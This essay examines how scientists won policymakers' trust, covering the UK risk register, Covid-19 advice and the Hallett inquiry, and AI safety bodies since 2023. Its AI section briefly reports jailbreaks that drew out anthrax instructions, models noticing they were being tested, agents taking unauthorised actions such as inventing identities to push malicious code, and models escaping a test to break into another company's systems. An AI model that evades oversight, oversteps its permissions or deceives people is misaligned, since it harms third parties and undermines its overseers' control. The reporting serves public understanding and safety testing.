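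The latest edition of the National Risk Register came out on 14 July 2026. Defence Online (2026) reported seven new risks, including interference in British democracy and cyber threats. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists attacks on water infrastructure and police systems among the new scenarios. According to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), the register rates a pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the most severe risks, with a potentially catastrophic impact and a high likelihood. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government now calls its approach "transparent by default", which is close to what the peers wanted. A minister also gives Parliament a yearly statement on resilience, though the peers had asked for a debate in both Houses and an independent audit.

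Covid-19 explains most of these changes better than the arguments of the centre's researchers and their allies, who had called for many of them beforehand. The government's register had suggested up to 100 deaths, so it was bound to revise its methods after a pandemic killed so many people. The public inquiry into the pandemic kept up the pressure, and the UK government (2025) described new arrangements for managing each catastrophic risk as part of its response to that inquiry. Other changes also followed events. When a peer asked Rees in 2020 whether his inquiry would cover threats to democracy, he thought they were beyond its remit, but they entered the register six years later. The researchers probably influenced the details and timing of the changes, because they had specific proposals ready when officials needed them.

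The dangers the centre was founded to study have gained least. In late 2025 Hilton found that the register still left out very unlikely disasters such as supervolcanic eruptions. It also left out AI risk, although the government discusses AI in a separate analysis of chronic risks and funds AI safety research. When asked about climate tipping points that autumn, a minister said that the register concentrates on emergencies likely within two to five years, as Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025) records. The peers' 15-year assessment would have suited such dangers much better.

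### From Westminster to the United Nations

The centre tried a similar approach internationally. From 2021 to 2023, it and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss think tank, brought together researchers and people from policy organisations to discuss how governments could jointly manage catastrophic risks. Eleven of the participants wrote *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023). The documented results are the network and its report. No government or UN body is known to have adopted a policy because of either, so the group can be credited with little beyond the contacts its members made.

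The UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, commissioned the centre to write a basic introduction to these risks and how institutions govern them. Two of the centre's researchers wrote it, and it was published as Sundaram and Mani (2025) in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. It was meant to inform a shorter briefing note, which came out in 2023, so any influence it had on the UN came mostly before it was published.

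A request like this is fairly good evidence of trust, because the officials could have asked someone else for definitions. It probably also reflects familiarity, since the 2021 guide already listed work on the disaster office's research agenda among the centre's achievements. Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine had increased interest in extreme risks, so the office would probably have commissioned an introduction from somebody.

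### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Sundaram and Mani also counted publications on existential and global catastrophic risk in English-language journals by where their authors were based. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8%, those in South America for 3.4% and those in Africa for 1.1%. Sundaram and Mani found no institution in Asia or Africa devoted explicitly to the subject.

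Two of the field's own members criticise this narrowness as part of a wider attack on the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at CSER. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the field's most influential work depends on three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable for people to become something more than human. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

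These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Oxford institute, defined existential risk to include any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. An official who hears that a policy reduces "existential risk" may not realise that the term can include a future most voters would welcome.

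They also call the field elitist, meaning that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce its influential members. They list the billionaires and technology investors, including Tallinn, who fund much of the work. They accept that an unusual view can be correct, but consider it risky for everyone to rely on one. They propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of the far future, recruiting more widely, and giving the public a say in what the field recommends. In Cash and colleagues' terms, this objection concerns legitimacy as well as credibility, so more accurate estimates would not fully answer it.

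People can want to prevent extinction for many reasons. The philosopher Toby Ord has appealed to duties between generations and the virtues of a civilisation as well as future wellbeing. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons support caring about extinction, but not the stronger claim that the distant future should outweigh the present. This is a fair reply to longtermists, but the reasons Cremer and Kemp accept are most of what a government needs to plan for a pandemic or a nuclear war.

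Another answer is that the field has changed. Sundaram and Mani describe a newer wave of research that draws on many disciplines and studies how failures spread through connected systems. They also mention a think tank that brings in Latin American perspectives. The change in methods seems real, but by their own figures, the field's authors still come mostly from a few rich countries.

The centre's record in Britain also shows the limits of the criticism. Rees asked the Lords to think like an insurer, and the peers recommended a longer outlook and less secrecy, which someone with no interest in transhumanism could support. The criticism matters more when researchers rank dangers or ask the public to accept large sacrifices for people who may never exist. An official can then reasonably ask which definition of catastrophe an adviser is using, and whether another definition would change the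 ranking.

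## Britain's scientific advice before and during Covid-19

Unlike the Cambridge researchers, who had to work for officials' attention, Britain's infectious disease specialists already had it through committees that had advised the health department for years. Yet when Covid-19 reached Britain in early 2020, the country's only national pandemic plan was for influenza, and the government abandoned it almost at once.

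Most of the evidence comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, a retired judge. It can compel people to testify and obtained more than 200 witness statements on preparedness alone, though many witnesses were explaining their own mistakes with hindsight. In the *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concluded that the planning system had failed the country's citizens.

### Why the plan was for influenza

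Before 2020 the government prepared for each kind of emergency by describing a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of the event. Its classified risk assessments had two for infectious disease:

| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new infection |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

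By June 2023 official figures put UK deaths involving Covid-19 at over 225,000, far above one scenario and well below the other.

The low figures go back to advice that an expert committee on dangerous pathogens gave in 2013. The committee had data from SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. It thought another new respiratory infection was probable, but warned that nobody could yet estimate how likely or how severe it would be. The health department still used SARS as its only model, and officials left out the committee's uncertainty when they turned its advice into a number.

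Officials had good reasons to worry about influenza. It had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, so they estimated the chance of another at 3% in any year, or about one in four over a decade. Experts across the Western world ranked it as the greatest pandemic risk, and Hallett agrees that it still is. But since 2000, coronaviruses had caused three of the four large outbreaks of dangerous new diseases that stopped short of a pandemic.

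The 2011 influenza plan also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, which in 2020 would have meant about 837,500 deaths. When officials told ministers that Britain was well prepared, they meant it could manage deaths on this scale, but a minister could easily have thought they meant it could prevent them.

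The expert committees mostly answered the questions that the health department sent them. Peter Horby, who chaired the group on new respiratory viruses, said the department neither expected nor encouraged the group to look further. The virologist Wendy Barclay, a member, said that assigned tasks filled its agendas and that she had assumed other groups were discussing other issues. The marine council described earlier also tries to give clients the advice they ask for, but governments know which fish they catch, whereas the health department did not know which disease to ask about.

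Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired the respiratory group before Horby, thinks a government committee should keep to its brief. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, thinks committees should spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on their own. Hallett agreed with Whitty. Van-Tam's rule makes responsibilities clear, but it works only if somebody else checks whether the government is asking the right questions, which nobody was doing.

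### What the exercises had shown

In February 2016 officials held Exercise Alice to rehearse their response to an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease deadlier than Covid-19 that had spread through South Korean hospitals the year before. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked for a paper on how South Korea had coped and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the exercise's 12 actions to anyone, and by 2020 it had completed neither the paper nor the comparison.

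That October more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that Britain's plans were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017. The record of their meeting does not mention this conclusion, but they did ask for work on more radical ways to control transmission. The board responsible for organising the follow-up left that work out of its plan, and later went a year without meeting. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

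Nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how to stop a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. Outsiders had little chance to ask that question. The Local Government Association, whose members would have had to help run any quarantine, first heard of Exercise Alice in 2022, through the inquiry.

Even the best-placed scientists could be heard but have little effect. In 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that the national risk assessment should do more to encourage prevention. He made the same point to officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was starting to sound like "a broken record". Officials seem to have accepted his advice but done little about it, so this does not look like a case of trusting an adviser too much.

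### How SAGE works

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) normally meets only during a crisis. The government's chief scientific adviser chairs it, and in a health emergency the chief medical officer for England co-chairs. In 2020 these were Patrick Vallance and Whitty, who chose scientists to suit the emergency because SAGE has no permanent members. Hallett (2025), in *Volume II*, reports that it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and that more than 350 scientists contributed, usually unpaid.

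Scientists and expert government advisers attend as participants and debate the evidence. Officials, including some from the prime minister's office, attend as observers and may only ask questions or clarify a point. Specialist groups on subjects such as disease modelling and human behaviour do much of the detailed work.

Vallance acknowledged that the organisers tended to pick experts they knew. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said that two London institutions dominated the modelling group and that this made its early advice less robust than it could have been. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural group, said there had been no time for a wider search. Whitty warned that a group that included every possible representative would be too large to debate anything. SAGE did not claim to advise on the economy, and Whitty thought somebody else should do so.

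At first most questions came from the Cabinet Office unit that handled emergencies, and from May 2020 from a Covid-19 taskforce there. The specialist groups could also set their own questions. Some official questions were too vague to answer, and others asked for more detail than the evidence could support. Departments also sent requests directly to the specialist groups, sometimes with almost impossible deadlines.

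SAGE's advice reached ministers mainly through its minutes, which gave one agreed account of the science, and through Vallance and Whitty in person. A review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had recommended a single statement of this kind. Whitty said the minutes described the central view and, where necessary, the spread of opinion around it. He thought it would not help to make ministers choose between rival scientists "in the heat of an emergency".

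Vallance and Whitty spoke several times a day and agreed the vast majority of the time. Hallett considers such close relationships essential in an emergency, and theirs probably made the advice faster and clearer. But two advisers who work this closely are a weak check on each other.

### The first lockdown

The government asked people to accept strict but voluntary limits on 16 March 2020 and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. SAGE's modellers had been slow to study a lockdown in detail. One of them, John Edmunds, explained, "It was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable". Whitty said it would have been very surprising for a scientific committee to propose something so drastic between emergencies unless a senior politician had asked. The scientists were waiting for a sign from ministers, but ministers could hardly consider a policy that nobody had worked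 out for them.

In a statement on her second report, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett summed up the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". She concluded that by mid-March the governments had received clear and compelling advice and had no choice but to lock down, though their own earlier failures had put them in that position. If the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

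According to the evidence she accepted, a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate has to come from a model, so it is more convincing as a sign of how much a week matters when infections are doubling every few days than as an exact count. It also cannot show how many of those deaths better advice would have prevented, since ministers might have hesitated anyway.

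By autumn 2020 scientists understood the virus much better, and on 21 September SAGE put a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown on a list of measures for ministers to consider. The government instead relied on milder rules until a second national lockdown began in England on 5 November. Hallett called the repetition of earlier failings inexcusable. Excessive trust in scientists can't explain this delay, because ministers had the advice and chose not to take it.

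### Who answers for a decision?

Ministers often said in 2020 that they were "following the science". This used scientists' credibility to support decisions that also depended on jobs, schooling and civil liberties. Hallett found that the phrase gave the false impression that the government was acting on SAGE's advice alone, and that some experts suffered appalling abuse and threats as a result. The phrase also allowed ministers to blame the science if a policy failed, and an adviser who disagreed could not easily say so in public.

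In the first months of the pandemic, the public could not check what SAGE had advised. The government began publishing SAGE's advice regularly on 29 May 2020. The minutes of SAGE's September meeting came out three weeks after it was held, and journalists and opposition politicians could then see that ministers had turned down a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown. The advice on economic and social effects remained much harder to see, so the public still could not tell what ministers had weighed against the science.

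David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had already set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, early that May. He objected to SAGE's secrecy and to the presence of the prime minister's chief aide, Dominic Cummings, at some of its meetings. King's group debated publicly online, published its own reports and called for a strategy to eliminate the virus from Britain. A few of its members also served on SAGE's specialist groups.

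Independent SAGE showed the public that qualified scientists disagreed, which agreed minutes tend to leave out. But its name could mislead people into thinking it was an official body. It also campaigned for a particular strategy, which made it closer to an issue advocate than an honest broker. Critics could reasonably say that it mixed scientific findings with political preferences. Its supporters could reply that the government did the same, less openly, when it claimed to be "following the science".

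The minutes let people check whether ministers did what their advisers suggested, and the rival group let them check whether other experts would have suggested something else. Ministers, not scientists, remain responsible for the decision. In *Module 1 report*, Walport says that only policymakers can make the hardest choices, such as whether to protect old people's lives with measures that disrupt children's education.

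The government can still withhold advice from the public. Hallett recommended that in an emergency it routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) promises to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but lets the government of the day judge whether releasing advice could do harm. The marine council's clients cannot withhold its fisheries advice in this way.

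### Was it groupthink?

Groupthink is the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Hallett found signs of it in three beliefs that officials shared before 2020: that Britain was well prepared, that a plan for influenza would work for any pandemic, and that there was no need to study in advance how to slow the spread of a virus. She blamed the whole system, including officials and ministers, rather than the scientific committees alone. International praise may have made the groupthink worse. In 2019 a global index of health security ranked Britain second overall and first for its ability to respond to an epidemic.

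Nine witnesses and one professional institute blamed groupthink at least partly. Four of the witnesses, including the former prime minister David Cameron, had been senior ministers, and groupthink is a comfortable explanation for them because it spreads the blame. The evidence of Whitty and his predecessor, Sally Davies, is more persuasive because they were criticising a system of medical advice that they had led.

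Two witnesses rejected the idea of groupthink: Jenny Harries, the head of the UK Health Security Agency, and the historian Claas Kirchhelle, who said that the weaknesses were well known and that officials had failed to act on warnings. The exercises largely support him. Cygnus showed that the plans were inadequate, and Alice prompted questions about quarantine, so at least some people were considering the right problems. Kirchhelle's account explains better than groupthink why so little happened after the exercises, although groupthink is the better explanation for why nobody rehearsed a coronavirus pandemic. Money and staff mattered too. A senior official warned in 2017 that the health department had committed too few people to the work, and planning for a possible no-deal departure from the European Union later took priority.

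The advisers have a reasonable defence. They did not set the budgets or decide when to lock down, and Hallett found that SAGE gave high-quality advice at extreme speed. Vallance said that no country can keep a plan ready for every disease, and that countries should build general abilities, such as testing, that they can adapt. Whitty pointed out that everybody wants scientific advice in an emergency, but scientists have to "elbow" their way in between emergencies. Two experts who gave evidence on disease surveillance thought it unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agreed.

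This defence is stronger for 2020 than for the years before it. Advisers could not make ministers pay for mass testing, but they could have asked more insistently what would happen if a coronavirus spread like influenza, as some of them now say.

### Modellers who had to build trust in a crisis

Many researchers in poorer countries had less access to government than the British scientists did. *Lessons learned from COVID-19 modelling efforts for policy decision-making* (Owek, Guleid and colleagues, 2024) drew on a survey, interviews and workshops with 147 researchers and 57 policymakers and advisers from 28 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Participants said that whether governments used their models depended heavily on relationships formed before the pandemic. One researcher said of building trust, "It can't happen overnight during an emergency". Another, in Africa, worked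 at an institute that had long carried out studies with the health ministry, and the ministry then invited its scientists to present their results several times. A third, in Latin America, said the government there had ignored scientists completely.

The survey is weaker evidence for this than the interviews are. About a fifth of the researchers who took it said they had working relationships with policymakers before the pandemic, and about a quarter said policymakers had used their results. The published figures do not show whether these were the same people. Participants also partly judged for themselves what counted as success. In addition, a government can use a model that turns out to be wrong.

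Owek and colleagues suggest that countries whose governments worked well with scientists, such as South Korea, generally did better than those where relations were strained, such as Brazil. But South Korea had also built up laboratories and isolation wards after its 2015 MERS outbreak, and that experience may explain its success as well as trust does.

*Framework to guide the use of mathematical modelling in evidence-based policy decision-making* (Oliwa, Guleid and colleagues, 2025) lists Britain's pandemic modelling group among its examples of close cooperation before Covid-19. The British modellers already had the relationships with policymakers that others were trying to build. These relationships brought them into government discussions in January 2020, but did not ensure that anyone had modelled a lockdown by then.

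Closeness can make that kind of omission more likely. Some participants in the international study said that working closely with government had reduced modellers' autonomy and affected the quality of their models. Edmunds's remark about political acceptability shows how this could happen without any pressure, because an adviser who knows ministers well may stop examining options they seem likely to reject. Hallett instead concludes from the same remark that the government should have told its advisers what it was trying to achieve and what it had ruled out.

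### Bringing in people who disagree

Policymakers listened to British scientists because they trusted them, but keeping the advice sound required people willing to question it. Hallett's main remedy is the "red team", a group from outside government that looks for flaws in a plan. It should include subject experts and non-experts who are good at testing arguments. She also recommended an independent statutory body to assess the country's preparedness, because departments had been assessing their own work.

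Ministers can challenge scientific advice without being scientists. During Exercise Cygnus, officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and the government wrote new rules for making such decisions. Oliver Letwin, another former minister, thought it would have been absurd for him to overrule the experts, but wished he had asked whether they were answering the right questions.

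A red team in 2017 might well have raised the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic, but Exercise Alice had already examined a similar scenario, and its recommendations led to no action. Criticism helps only if somebody has to respond to it, so Hallett's proposal that governments publish an action plan within six months of every exercise might have done as much good as a red team.

The inquiry finished its hearings in March 2026 and plans to keep publishing reports, on subjects such as vaccines, care homes and the economy, into early 2027. The government broadly accepted the second report's recommendations that month. To address narrow expertise, Hallett wanted a register of willing experts, refreshed through open calls for applications. The Cabinet Office says that a register already exists and that officials will improve how they choose people from it during 2026. It describes open calls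 only as a longer-term ambition, because sorting the applications could take a lot of work. Without open calls, officials will probably keep choosing mostly scientists they already know.

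## AI researchers in and around government since 2023

In early 2020 British ministers could at least call on scientists who had advised them for years. When governments became alarmed about advanced AI in 2023, few employed anyone who could test it, and many of the people who could worked for the companies that made it. Since then AI researchers have tried to win the trust of national governments by taking government jobs, writing a shared assessment for many countries, and working in legislators' offices.

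### A government laboratory for testing AI

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls them saying that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park and announced the AI Safety Institute, which would test the most capable models before and after release. He said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that companies should not "mark their own homework".

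By February 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, hired 23 researchers and begun testing unreleased models. It now has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Technical staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies.

Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. Giving up such large potential gains is a clearer sign of independence than a declaration of interests, and officials can understand it without knowing about AI. However, some people describe a job at the institute as a government "tour of duty", and an examiner who hopes to work for a company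 later has a reason not to offend it.

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on the most serious risks rather than on bias or free speech. The institute has close ties to the centre of government. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* identifies Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Findings can therefore reach the prime minister quickly, but a second opinion on them would have to come from someone other than Leung.

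### Access that companies can withdraw

At Bletchley the leading companies agreed to "deepen access" to their models, as the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported. They have largely done so. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute gets recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public as too dangerous. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

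In much of its testing, the institute tries to make a model do what it should refuse to do. New York Times journalists watched four of its experts coax a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. In another test, the institute broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the companies so that they can be fixed. Ministers who cannot follow the research can still watch a demonstration like this. That makes it easier to believe than an estimate of the chance of extinction, although they would need a biologist to tell them whether the anthrax instructions work.

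The institute has no power to regulate, and companies do not tell it how they train their models. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders have to take that part on trust. Testing is also getting harder, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of the institute's runs. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe, though bad behaviour still proves that the model is capable of it.

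Some of the institute's own tests have gone wrong. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which AI agents tried out cyberattacks. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do. It found no resulting harm. The figures come from the institute's own records, so it seems to have followed the marine scientists' first rule of repairing trust, which is to admit a mistake quickly.

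### What ministers did with the findings

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's findings will "inform policy decisions", but this is a statement of intent. The best-documented effect of the institute's work is that AI companies have strengthened their safeguards after the institute broke them. The companies' own testers or outside researchers would probably have found some of the same flaws.

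The law changed much less. Sunak thought Britain should understand AI before regulating it. Labour then promised legislation, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no sign of a bill by September 2026, two months after Andy Burnham became prime minister. The government had also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency. Narayan defended voluntary testing that summer but did not rule out a law.

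On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in British safeguards. Two are that the government has no legal right to examine a model and that it cannot stop unsafe development. The MPs want a new law and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute would supply the evidence, the regulator would enforce the rules, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

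Keeping testing separate from enforcement makes sense because companies may be more open with scientists who cannot punish them. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill could lose access to the model that most needs testing.

### An assessment that governments advise on but do not approve

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific report, partly inspired by the United Nations climate panel, the IPCC. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI and now warns about its dangers, agreed to lead it. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

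A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The team then sent a full draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept, and made no policy recommendations. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, but for this report their nominees only advise. This protects the writers from diplomatic bargaining, but it also makes the report easier for governments to ignore, because they never agreed to the text.

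The choice of senior advisers helps with legitimacy, because it included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such warnings. But Britain has an unusually large role. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for its AI Security Institute, so other governments have to trust the British not to steer the result.

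Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls the first edition the best available synthesis of the evidence, but points out that it is not a consensus. Its writers chose sources by their own judgement and did not require peer review. IPCC authors debate the evidence until they agree, and where they can't, they report the uncertainty on a fixed scale. Bommasani, who also helped write the second edition, wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to organise a similar process. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, but Bommasani thinks it can manage this with rules on conflicts of interest.

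The second edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. It also adds scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament had shown how badly forecasters underestimated AI. Bengio and colleagues want to help officials with the "evidence dilemma", their term for the choice between acting early, perhaps with the wrong remedy, and waiting for proof, which may leave people unprotected. The same dilemma divided lawmakers in California.

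A yearly report struggles to keep up with AI. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that, according to the institute's research, the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months by February 2026. At that rate, task length would grow more than fivefold between editions.

Governments have noticed the report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition, and India planned to showcase it at its AI summit. When Singapore's government brought scientists together in May 2026 to agree on research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote up the results as a complement to the report. These are signs of access to governments and of one group of advisers using another's work, but it is much harder to find a national law or decision that a government adopted because of the report.

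### The Horizon fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit founded in 2022, recruits people who know about AI and other new technologies, trains them, and helps pay for them to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The host office chooses its fellow and gets a specialist it could not otherwise afford. A fellow in a legislator's office can answer the legislator's questions the same day and may help draft bills.

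In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that much of the money for the fellowships came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows. Fellows had gone to the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and to congressional committees that would help write any AI rules. Open Philanthropy also funded research on AI catastrophe and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that a billionaire's worries were shaping the agenda through staff whose funding few people knew about, and that the resulting rules would favour the leading AI companies.

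Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that they were separate organisations and that the fellows worked for their host offices, not for a funder.

Horizon listed fellows and their placements on its own website, where Politico found many of them, so "undisclosed" is too strong a word for this arrangement. But a campaigner who meets a Senate aide is unlikely to look up who pays the aide's salary. A funder also doesn't need to give orders if the programme mostly attracts people who already share the funder's concerns. A fellow can give honest advice and still lead an office to hear more about one danger than another. Senators could judge this more easily if fellows told the people they met who was paying them.

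That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows in Congress. Legislators who depend on free specialists will hear from whoever can afford to send them, so the more lasting remedy would be for Congress to hire its own specialists.

The fellowships gave researchers access, but their effect on the law is hard to see. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, the kind of rule that worried the critics, but the proposal did not become law.

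### A change of president

At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said the United States wanted to address every kind of AI risk, including threats to humanity. In February 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said at the Paris summit in the same series that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety.

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The American AI Safety Institute, set up at about the same time as the British one, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since changed its name again, and its budget of about $10 million a year is roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The second *International AI Safety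 Report* lists China but not the United States among the countries that nominated experts, although many American academics worked on it.

Researchers kept some of their access. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that resembled the British approach. But the order had been the researchers' main success in Washington, and it lasted less than 15 months because a president can cancel an order without Congress's approval. In Britain, a Conservative prime minister set up the institute and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. Its shift towards security, days after Vance's speech, may have made it easier to defend to both Washington and British voters.

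### What evidence reaches American regulators

Researchers outside government can still write to it. American agencies that propose a rule usually have to invite public comments and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. It excluded more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals, and used language models to find and help classify the sources that the rest cited.

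| Who commented | Sources cited, compared with businesses | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 2.4 times | 8.2 times |

*The figures compare comments of equal length.*

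Businesses cited less evidence in these comments than any other kind of organisation. That doesn't support some scholars' fear that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. But companies can also influence officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, so they may not need to cite evidence in their comments.

About 42% of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, which had not been peer reviewed. The share did not differ reliably between kinds of commenter. AI researchers publish preprints because their field moves fast, but doing so could make their evidence easier to dismiss. In 2025 Trump withdrew a Biden memorandum on using the best available science and told agencies to rely on "gold standard" science that is reproducible and transparent.

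Many commenters also cited themselves, and 38 of the 779 organisations in this part of the study made 55% of the self-citations. The 38 included civil society groups, companies, universities and trade associations. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses, although Tran and colleagues, who report these figures, suggest that businesses refer to their own research most often.

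Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite more of every kind of source. This is a weak inference, because a campaign can cite 50 sources that all support one policy. The study did not record which policies the commenters wanted, or whether regulators changed anything in response. The paper cites other research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

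### Did the safety researchers have too much influence?

Critics have argued since 2023 that researchers who fear catastrophe reached ministers too early and too easily, taking up time that ministers could have given to biased software, surveillance or lost jobs. Context's *Britain's AI Summit* reports that campaigners held rival events around the Bletchley summit to make this point. They also complained that the big technology companies had seats while Britain's competition and data protection regulators were absent. The Atlantic Council's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* criticised the summit's opaque process and a guest list crowded with American and European research institutions, many with funding from those companies.

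The critics gained more evidence when the British institute later dropped bias from its work and the international report narrowed its scope in a similar way. The report's editors point out that a new United Nations scientific panel covers the broader subjects, but that panel has no laboratory comparable to the British institute, which has £66 million a year.

A related objection is that safety research serves the companies. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit AI firms. The British arrangement fits this description fairly well, since companies get expert testing from the state and can tell customers about it, but no law obliges them to act on the results.

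Other critics think the researchers' influence holds back a useful technology. When Sunak announced the institute, some warned that it would slow innovation or repeat work companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye. Vance made a similar argument in his Paris speech.

The researchers' best reply is that some of their warnings have come true. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This makes it harder to call the dangers speculative, but does not show that ministers divided their attention well. The complaint about attention is persuasive, but the one about innovation is weaker because Britain had passed no general AI law that could have slowed anyone down. People who worry about bias and people who worry about extinction had both asked for legislation without getting it.

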